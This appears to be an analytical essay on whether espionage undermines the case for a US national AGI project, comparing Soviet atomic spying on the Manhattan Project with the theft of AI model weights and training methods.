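# The espionage objection to a national AGI project

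## The proposal for a national AGI project and the objection from espionage

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. Private companies in the United States are trying to build it. Since 2024, some writers and officials have proposed that the federal government lead the effort instead, funding it and keeping it secret, as it did with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Their main reason is rivalry with China. They think the first country to build very advanced AI might gain a military advantage that no other country could undo.

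Critics of this plan object that spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, on which it is modeled. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb by 1949. The critics argue that secrecy would probably fail for AI too, and that an American lead would not last.

### The proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for a national AGI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says the government need not literally nationalise the companies,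 and compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The project's goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects it soon after AGI and thinks it would make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He doesn't want a company's chief executive to have sole command of it, and he doubts that competing start-ups would slow down when safety required it. He also writes that protection from spies is in some sense reason enough by itself for a national project.

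Five months later the idea reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, made it the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted for. The Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and named two specific steps, neither of which concerns secrecy. It recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves a programme's orders to the front of the queue. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

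The recommendation drew criticism at once. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind it "threadbare". Chessen and Martell (2025) also want American leadership in AGI, but in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* they say they would rather copy the Apollo programme, which they regard as an effort of the whole society.

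No project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes was publicly known as of December 2026. The nearest candidate is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents it as a science programme that joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. According to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, agencies had committed more than five billion dollars to it by July 2026, and its 278 projects use AI to speed up research. Aschenbrenner's project would instead build AGI in secret.

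In September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Days later he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force for coordinating federal policy (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its name could suggest a national AGI project, but it has no laboratory. Trump had also floated partial public ownership of AI companies in June (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). At the end of October, Ackerman was still arguing for nationalisation as something yet to happen (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast have not passed, so it remains open.

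### What a spy would be after

Aschenbrenner says such a project would have to protect two assets, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. A person can carry many of these methods out of the building in their head.

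Compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run models, is much harder to steal because the chips fill large buildings and use a lot of power. A thief still needs their own compute, which is one reason a theft might not let a rival catch up with its victim.

### The argument in steps

Call the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present position the leader's *lead*. The objection then has four premises:

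1. The Manhattan Project, the best-guarded secret programme in American history, leaked to a rival.
2. A national AGI project would leak at least as badly.
3. A leak would let a rival catch up.
4. The case for the project depends on a lead that lasts.

The conclusion is that the project would not deliver what justifies it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make most of this argument in a few paragraphs of *The Manhattan Trap*. They write that capable states may steal model weights despite strict security, and that people can still be bribed, extorted or swayed by ideology. In a shorter version, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), they judge that an AI project would be at least as hard to guard as the atomic bomb was.

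Current events give the middle premises some support. Witnesses told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Even so, the argument has a gap between its third and fourth premises, because "catch up" and "lasts" are vague. Let *L* be the lead that the project would have without any theft, *s* the time that theft saves the rival, and *N* the lead that the project's supporters need. The lead left after the theft is *L* − *s*, and the objection succeeds only if that is smaller than *N*. Suppose that *L* is 24 months and theft saves the rival 10 months. Despite this serious leak, the project keeps a lead of 14 months,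 and whether that is a failure depends on *N*. Katzke and Futerman write only that theft could negate "some of the lead". To reach the objection's conclusion, a critic needs to estimate how much of the lead would be lost.

### Aschenbrenner's opposite conclusion

Aschenbrenner, the project's best-known advocate, stresses the danger of spying. In 2024 he wrote that the leading AI companies treated security as an afterthought, and that within 12 to 24 months they would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China. He accepts something close to the second and third premises, but applies them to private companies and concludes that the government has to step in.

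He argues that only a state has the tools to stop another state. It can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, put soldiers around data centres and draw on the expertise of its own intelligence agencies. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme in security, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that getting the probability below 10% would more or less take a government project. Much of his argument depends on this one person's guess.

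Aschenbrenner also concedes that the government's own record is imperfect. His examples of state hacking include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an atomic weapons programme whose computers were not connected to outside networks. Both victims were states, so the examples give little reason to think that government ownership keeps out attackers this strong.

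Still, by his argument, showing that a national project would leak is not enough to refute the proposal if private companies would leak more. Security also slows a project down, but he argues that a country that gives up 10 percent of its pace and keeps its discoveries is better off than one that runs at full speed and loses everything to theft. In the notation above, a national project might have a smaller *L* than the companies would and still keep a larger lead, because it shrinks *s* by more. Since no arrangement can guarantee perfect secrecy, the fair comparison is between the leads that each would leave after theft.

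There is another alternative, which is that nobody races. Katzke and Futerman favour it, and their version of the espionage objection leads there.

### Katzke and Futerman's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. The United States then faces a dilemma. Rivals that can spy on its project may keep pace with it, and rivals that can't may attack it rather than wait for an enemy to become unbeatable. The attack could be a limited one, using cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or perhaps even tactical nuclear weapons.

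They consider and reject several replies to the objection. Rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might try to hide how close it is, but its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would reveal it. China might hold back because it expects to win, but that would require a race so close that it left no margin for safety.

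Spying can also partly succeed, a case that neither half of the dilemma covers. A rival's agents might learn exactly how far ahead the Americans are and copy a few methods, while the rival stays a year behind. Because it is behind, the rival would have a motive to attack, and its spying would give it good intelligence for doing so. This case is arguably worse than either half of the dilemma.

The other half of the dilemma is also uncertain, because a rival that cannot steal may still refrain from attacking. It may fear nuclear retaliation or doubt that superintelligence will be as powerful as promised. It may also try quiet sabotage or bargain. Aschenbrenner proposes a bargain in which the American coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that give up their own projects. So the dilemma identifies two serious risks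 without proving that one of them must come true. The threat of attack also depends little on who runs the project. If superintelligence is as decisive as Katzke and Futerman assume, a private American company on the verge of building it would alarm Beijing too. This half of the dilemma is therefore an argument against racing at all, and it does not favour companies over a national project.

They instead want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. They model this as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other side also shows restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best by matching the other's choice.

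The deal then depends on trust, and an example from the paper shows that a little distrust can ruin it. Suppose the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. Suppose it also thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about national survival will build one, because building carries the lower risk.

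Verification is supposed to bring the 20 percent down. Katzke and Futerman expect intelligence agencies to spot a forbidden project by its dedicated computing sites, with outside auditors and controls built into chips as further checks. The visibility that makes a race hard to keep secret would also make a treaty easier to police. Detection would work less well if superintelligence were developed in data centres that companies already operate for ordinary customers, because a forbidden training run would be harder to tell apart from their normal work.

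### Gwern's question

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year, or at most two, before China. Even if no spy ever got in, every other government would learn from the news alone that AGI is possible and that it had better hurry. Those governments could then imitate, borrow or steal.

In his account, the winner could launch massive cyberattacks on Chinese AI programmes, seek approval for air strikes on the mainland, license the technology to Beijing, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrive. He doubts that advocates of a race have chosen any of these options, or that a real government would carry out the drastic ones. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't help if its owners have already ruled out every plan that would work. He cites the precedent of the early atomic age, when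 bombing Moscow might have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen.

Aschenbrenner's essays outline an answer. The winner would use its head start to harden its defences against new weapons and to set up a nonproliferation regime, offering benefits to countries that join and, if necessary, using enforcement against those that don't. But Gwern is asking about the case in which enforcement is necessary. The offer would be enough only if China, a year behind and with its own chips and researchers, preferred it to finishing its own system. Otherwise the United States would again be left with cyberattacks and air strikes, and only months in which to use them.

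Espionage makes the question more urgent by shortening the time available. It also suggests testing *N* by whether the lead would last long enough to carry out a specific plan. A defender who doesn't name a plan has no basis for saying how long is enough.

### How long the lead has to last

The fourth premise, as worded, is too strong. Aschenbrenner wants a lead that covers a dangerous period, and does not promise a permanent one. He contrasts a lead of one to two years, which would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, with a lead of one to two months, which would mean a breakneck arms race with no margin. On his view, a project with the longer lead could use three months of it to delay its next training run if safety tests looked ambiguous, and still be ahead.

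Critics reasonably reply that a race tends to use up the margin it is supposed to create. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition shifts people and money from research on controlling AI to making it more capable. They add that methods of control may stop working as systems improve by orders of magnitude, so a year could be very little time for the work. Theft makes this worse. Aschenbrenner imagines officials debating a three-month delay just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government project would handle such a moment well, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

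Time spent on safety tests also reduces the project's military advantage. Three months of testing shorten the military lead by three months, so a defender of the proposal who counts the full lead towards both safety and military advantage is counting it twice.

It is also no longer obvious that using a lead to slow down requires a national project. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that private companies would need to coordinate to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI joined its competitor Anthropic in pledging to slow development, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Company leaders also signed a safety accord with Trump. These promises are voluntary, and binding safeguards stalled in Congress, so the promises are weak evidence of what companies would do with a Chinese rival close behind.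 But they do show that companies can agree to slow down somewhat without merging into a state programme.

Defenders have a second, more ambitious argument, that a short lead could become decisive. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress might speed up enormously. Aschenbrenner speaks of making a decade's leaps in a year. At that pace, a rival six months behind would trail by what used to be five years of progress, and even a two-month lead would equal about twenty months of earlier progress. A lead that looks trivial today could then prove decisive before the rival caught up, and it would not need to last longer than that.

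Katzke and Futerman answer that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in military power, large enough to defeat even an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress is gradual, losing states will see the result coming and will spy or intervene in time, and the technology will spread across borders anyway. If progress is sudden, a lead may give a real advantage, but there is also a real danger of losing control, because nobody has time to develop new safeguards. They conclude that winning is least safe under the conditions where a short lead is enough to win. Someone who thinks that control will turn out to be easy, or that a Chinese superintelligence would be just as dangerous, can accept all of this and still want to race. But anyone who argues both that a short lead would be decisive and that it would buy plenty of time for safety would have to explain how both could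 hold in the same few months.

The speed-up also makes a leak more damaging. If a rival stole the weights of an automated AI researcher just as the acceleration began, it could start the same process itself, and Aschenbrenner writes that any American lead would then vanish. He calls this perhaps the scenario that most keeps him awake. The value of *s* therefore depends heavily on when the theft happens. A project could lose secrets for years and still keep a useful lead, then lose nearly all of it if the weights were stolen as the acceleration began.

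## What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project and how much time it saved

The espionage objection starts from the Manhattan Project. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, using a design that its spies had supplied. Historians disagree about how much later the Soviet test would have come without the spies.

### The spies

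Atomic secrets reached Moscow before the Manhattan Project existed. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked for a British minister, passed on a secret British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

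The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He joined the British bomb programme, volunteered to help Soviet intelligence, and came to the United States in late 1943 with a delegation of British scientists. He worked on separating uranium in New York and, from 1944, at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He played a major part in developing the design that the Soviets later copied. The Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers him by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

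Fuchs spied out of political conviction. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015) quotes Fuchs's confession, in which he described splitting his mind into two compartments, one for friendships and one for secret work, and called this "a controlled schizophrenia". American codebreakers exposed him in the late 1940s by decrypting wartime Soviet cables in an operation called Venona. The cables described a senior scientist who had moved from Columbia University to Los Alamos, and few people fitted that description. British investigators confronted Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950 and spent nearly a decade in prison.

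Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave from Los Alamos, he sought out Soviet intelligence in New York and offered his help. Hall was also a communist, but in old age he said he had spied to balance the great powers. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation because it was easier to give in 1997 than in 1944. However, notes from the KGB's archives show that Hall gave a similar reason at the time, telling his contact that the Soviet Union should keep up with the project so that nobody could blackmail it at the peace conference. The decrypted cables exposed Hall as well. Prosecutors never charged him, because he did not confess and the American government was unwilling to reveal in court that it had broken the Soviet code.

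Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of industrial spies, recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who made models of parts for the bomb's explosive trigger. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says the KGB made the mistake that destroyed this network when, short of couriers, it sent one man, Harry Gold, to meet both Fuchs and Greenglass on the same trip. After Fuchs confessed, the FBI found Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg.

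The Soviets also had spies outside Los Alamos. Russell McNutt, an engineer, helped design the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had recruited in Moscow, joined the project by luck when the US Army drafted him and assigned him to it. The list of known spies may still be incomplete. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that historians confirmed another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in September 2019, and Haynes says that the decrypted cables contain code names that nobody has matched to a person.

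The known spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees, but they passed on a lot of information. After the war, the physicist Yakov Terletsky joined the Soviet secret police department that handled atomic intelligence and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American.

### The implosion design

A nuclear explosion requires a critical mass, which is enough uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way. The method fails with plutonium, because some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and start the chain reaction while the pieces are still coming together. The bomb then blows itself apart with little force.

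Implosion gets round this problem by using explosives to crush a ball of plutonium very quickly and evenly from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. A ball too small to explode at normal density therefore becomes more than a critical mass when the explosives go off. The Americans used this design in the bombs they tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki.

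Soviet physicists could work out much of the theory alone. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about ten kilograms of fuel would be enough for a bomb. But Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on, and Holloway says that the information about spontaneous fission was "totally new to them". Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, judge that the most valuable thing Moscow learned from Fuchs and Hall was that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle.

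Fuchs and Hall separately described the same device, which made it much less likely that the design was a trick. A single agent may exaggerate what he knows or be working for the other side, and Beria already suspected that the Americans were feeding him false information to make him waste money. Greenglass added a machinist's view of one component. The scientists in charge also wanted to be sure of the design because they had reason to think that Beria would have them shot if the first test failed.

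### Why security failed

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a security force that read mail and listened to telephone calls. Wellerstein points out that it caught no spies at Los Alamos. Officials did not know how badly they were doing. Aftergood (2014) found a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, which states that prompt action had kept any substantial information from getting out.

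Security failed partly because it had other targets. Haynes says that its main concern was Germany, followed by Japan, Italy, and then the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. Groves also worked hard to hide the project from Congress, because he feared that politicians would discover its enormous budget and cut it off, or investigate him after the war. He later told Congress that his security system had focused mainly on preventing leaks and indiscretions, and less on finding disloyal staff.

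The agencies responsible for catching spies also got in each other's way. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project, and the FBI took a couple of years to find out about it. When the chemist Martin Kamen had lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer in San Francisco, surveillance teams from both agencies tried to enter the restaurant at once. The project also could not be very selective about whom it hired, because it needed the world's best physicists in the middle of a world war, and a significant number of them sympathised with the Soviet Union.

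Counterintelligence had some successes. The FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, meeting a Soviet military intelligence officer. The Army then activated Hiskey's reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, lost his place on the project after offering secrets to a Communist organiser whose house the FBI had bugged.

So the leak is weaker evidence against secrecy than it may seem, because a national AGI project would presumably treat its main rival as its top threat. But Fuchs went on spying in Britain until early 1949, even though the FBI had turned its whole wartime counterintelligence operation towards the Soviets in 1945 and the British had every reason to do the same.

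### What the government published

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the history as a delicate balance between openness and secrecy. The history set out the main methods of making bomb fuel and the size of the effort, but left out many technical details. Officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of what it contained anyway. They also hoped a clear boundary between public and secret information would stop tens of thousands of former employees from saying more.

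The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers they drafted into their own project. The stolen papers could not serve this purpose because Beria let almost nobody see them. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had to pass off what he read in them as his own suggestions, which earned him a great reputation for intuition. A Jackson Free Press review of *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin's book on the end of the American atomic monopoly, credits openly published American reports with helping the Soviets most. If that is right, popular accounts credit the spies with some progress that came from published material.

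### Estimates of the time saved

Some accounts give the spies nearly all the credit for the Soviet bomb but don't say when the Soviets would have built one on their own, so they don't help measure the time saved. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test the "direct result" of Soviet infiltration, and some writers on AI attribute the Soviets' four-year catch-up to immense espionage.

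Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That implies that spying saved two to three years. The FAS, an American scientists' organisation, mentions estimates of about two years. These are informed judgements and nobody has derived them from a detailed model of the Soviet programme, but there is evidence that spying did save time. Kurchatov wrote during the war that the stolen material let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". According to Haynes, the Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and producing plutonium, and the Soviets learned which ones did not work. He thinks they got the bomb "much faster and much cheaper", which was important for a country that the war had devastated.

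American forecasts provide a rough check on Holloway's date. The forecasters did not take the spies into account, so they were in effect predicting when the Soviets would get a bomb without them. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, reports that the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take five years, or until about 1951. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the probable date, and Groves at one point told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years. Bethe and Seitz's forecast agrees with Holloway's date, but the forecasts varied so widely that one of them was likely to agree by chance.

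In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. The Soviets did not trust what they had stolen, so separate teams checked it and redid the work, which may have taken as long as the theft saved. Wellerstein also thinks the repeated work makes the time saved hard to quantify. But checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so the extra work probably did not cancel the whole benefit. Gordin concedes that the spying spared the Soviets a lot of uncertainty. Without it, they might have had bad luck and, for example, spent a year or two on a gun-type plutonium bomb.

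History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts that in the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and that angry Soviet scientists published the secret record in reply. The scientists admitted that intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but said it had left them many questions to solve.

Stolen information could also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that were wrong. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists tried in vain until early 1954 to make a practical weapon from this approach. The hydrogen bomb they tested in August 1953 used a different, original design by Andrei Sakharov.

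### Uranium and plutonium

Spying could not save more time because design was a fairly small part of the job. Most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the uranium or plutonium, according to Wellerstein. The nearest counterpart in AI is chips. In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get uranium. Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, though the metal later turned out to be fairly common.

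The Soviets made their first important uranium find in Germany, where Khariton and a colleague discovered a hundred tons of hidden uranium oxide. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. If it also brought the bomb forward by a year, this one stockpile saved a third to a half as much time as Holloway estimates all the spies saved together. In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in their occupation zone in Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet programme, and about half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it.

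Plutonium production caused further delays. Kurchatov promised a bomb in 1947, but problems with the first production reactor shut it down for a year, and the date slipped to August 1949. The Soviets had received the American design in 1945, about four years before they could test it. Without the spies, their physicists could have used much of that time to work out implosion themselves.

Even if the Soviets had failed, they had another route to a bomb. They obtained their first highly enriched uranium in 1951, and Holloway says they would have built a gun-type bomb first if they had got the uranium sooner. The spies therefore probably didn't save them much more than two or three years. But the spies had also passed on information about enrichment, so without them the Soviets might have taken longer to get the uranium.

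The stolen design did help with the uranium shortage in one way, by showing the Soviets that a plutonium bomb would work, so they could choose the route that suited their ore. Their low-grade ore was adequate for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The leak therefore weakened the Western attempt to stop them by buying up uranium.

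### The American monopoly with and without spies

The American monopoly lasted about four years. Holloway's dates imply that it would have lasted roughly six to seven without spies. In the notation used earlier, *L* is six to seven years and *s* is two to three. On these figures, the spies shortened the monopoly by between a third and a little over two-fifths. If Gordin's doubts are right, *s* is close to zero and the monopoly would have lasted about four years anyway.

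The American monopoly on the bomb was going to end with or without espionage. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and after Hiroshima Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he wanted. Gordin thinks American forecasters underestimated what a dictator could do by forcing a ruined economy to put the bomb first. If Holloway is right, perfect security would have prolonged the monopoly by a few years at most.

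But the Soviets were still behind after the American monopoly ended. At the end of 1950, more than a year after their first test, they had five atomic bombs, while the United States had nearly 300. The United States had already had nine in 1946, so by arsenal size the Soviets were more than four years behind.

### Stalin's decision on Korea

A few years' difference may still have had large consequences. Stalin had refused several requests from Kim Il-sung, the leader of North Korea, for permission to invade the South, but he agreed in 1950. Haynes says Stalin gave three reasons for changing his mind: the communist victory in China, a speech in which the American Secretary of State left South Korea out of the area under direct American protection, and the Soviet bomb, which he thought would deter Truman from using atomic weapons against the North.

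The invasion came in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. By Holloway's estimate, without spies the Soviet Union would not yet have had a bomb, so Stalin would have lacked one of his three reasons for approving it. He might have refused again or waited. He might also have agreed for the other two reasons, since he had told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Haynes calls the bomb a contributing factor in the war, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

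Haynes also thinks it mattered that the Soviet Union got the bomb under Stalin and not under one of his successors. But Stalin lived until March 1953, so a delay to 1951 or 1952 would probably not have changed that.

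## What a thief gains from an AI developer, compared with a bomb design

Soviet spies brought home a bomb design, and the Soviet Union then needed about four years to make the plutonium and test a bomb. A spy in an AI company could bring home the finished model, or the methods for making it. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without a spy, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

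### Model weights

Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a bomb than stealing its blueprint. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that the Nazis had obtained an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. A thief can use the weights as soon as they are loaded onto suitable chips, whereas the Soviet teams had to check the stolen bomb design and redo the work. The thief can also make unlimited copies, and the victim keeps the original and may not notice the theft.

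The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, but doing the work of a million people takes a great many copies. A shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle than the Soviet shortage of plutonium, which at first ruled out even a single bomb. China already has large data centres, so a shortage would limit how much it could do with a stolen model but would not delay the first use. Some dangerous jobs, such as finding a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, may not need many copies.

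Weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. An engineer with the file and the code that runs it can work out the model's structure, but not the data and training steps that produced the weights. The thief can train the stolen model further, but when the victim builds a better one, the thief has to steal again or catch up alone. For this reason, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, an OpenAI model from the previous year, would not do much for China without the recipe for training it. He thinks theft of weights becomes a grave danger once the models are AGI.

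### Algorithmic secrets

Unpublished training methods are the closest counterpart to a bomb design, because some of them are short enough to remember. The most valuable thing Moscow learned from Fuchs and Hall, that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle, fits in one sentence. Aschenbrenner compares AI methods to the strategies of trading firms, whose staff told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's edge. He guesses that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, though in 2024 thousands had access to the most important secrets. A rival might get the methods without a spy by offering one of these people $100 million to change jobs.

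A thief who has the methods still needs chips and data to train a model. The thief also needs know-how that nobody has written down, such as a sense of which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. Researchers learn this by working with people who have it, so a rival gains more from hiring an experienced researcher than from copying that researcher's files. Still, the Soviets' 10,000 pages of reports included plenty of detailed engineering, so spies can steal more than short ideas.

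The value of stolen methods depends on where progress comes from. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing methods will produce very advanced AI if developers train large enough models with enough compute. If that is right, AI may have no secret comparable to implosion, and spying on methods matters less. Aschenbrenner thinks methods and compute contribute about equally. He also expected developers to hit a "data wall", where they would run short of text and more compute would no longer help. He thought China would be stuck there, however many chips it had, unless it stole the methods for getting past it.

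Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as one possible way past the wall. Seven months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own change in reinforcement learning. American agencies also accuse DeepSeek of distillation, so R1 was perhaps not entirely independent work. But if Fedasiuk is right, a Chinese company made a large advance in one of the areas where Aschenbrenner feared China would depend on theft.

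### A worked illustration

Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and a two-year lead in methods (both numbers are invented). Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about three, which makes a factor of ten over two years. The leader therefore gets ten times as much out of each chip and has ten times as many, so its advantage is 100 to 1.

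If the rival steals all the methods, the leader's advantage falls to 10 to 1. If we assume, as Aschenbrenner does, that growth in compute contributes as much to progress as better methods do, each side improves by a factor of ten a year. A rival behind by 100 to 1 then needs two years to reach the leader's present position, and one behind by 10 to 1 needs one year. In the notation used earlier, *L* is 24 months and *s* is 12.

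Theft saves less time if progress comes mainly from scale. Suppose two years of better methods are worth only a factor of two. Stealing them then cuts the advantage from 20:1 to 10:1, and by the same calculation the thief saves less than six months.

A rival that steals the weights gets the leader's current model at once, but can run only a tenth as many copies, say 100,000 to the leader's million. When both sides start work on the next model, the leader's advantage is still close to 100 to 1.

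The example overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes that both sides use the same share of their chips for training. A leader with many customers needs chips to serve them. If it uses a fifth of its chips for training, and a rival with a tenth as many chips uses all of them, the rival trains with half as many chips as the leader.

The leader may also lose its advantage in chips. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. If so, stealing enough to match American methods could be enough for China to win. For now, export controls help preserve the American lead in chips. He guesses that they roughly triple Chinese developers' computing costs, which is about the factor that a year of better methods saves. Stealing a year's worth of improvements would therefore cancel the effect of the controls.

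### Theft of an automated AI researcher

The hardest case for defenders of a national project is the theft of a model that can do AI research. Stealing an ordinary model's weights doesn't show the thief how to build the next model, but a model that can do AI research could help the thief work that out. Aschenbrenner's fear that any American lead would vanish is reasonable at the moment of the theft, because both sides would then have the same model doing their research.

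The leader could pull ahead again after the theft. AI research takes chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers, and the rival in the illustration has a tenth as many. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, the rival would work at a tenth of the leader's speed. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If speed instead rises with the square root of the number of chips, the rival works at about a third of the leader's speed. Starting from the same point, the rival then takes a little over three years to make the progress the leader makes in one, and finishes about two years behind.

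That result depends on the leader keeping its chip advantage, preventing a second theft and not pausing for long. Aschenbrenner expects China might skip safety precautions that a responsible American project would take, and the leader would lose part of its lead by taking them. However, a stolen AI researcher may go out of date. If it has to learn from the newest results to stay useful, the thief must keep retraining it, which also takes chips.

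In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals the weights of an American model that speeds up AI research, but China still trails because it has fewer chips. The writers chose this outcome, so it illustrates the chip limit but isn't evidence for it. Even in this scenario, the remaining American lead is only months.

### The Google case

The first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage was that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, though a judge later overturned part of it. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes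 thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights or a recipe for training a model. Ding was also founding a company in China, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

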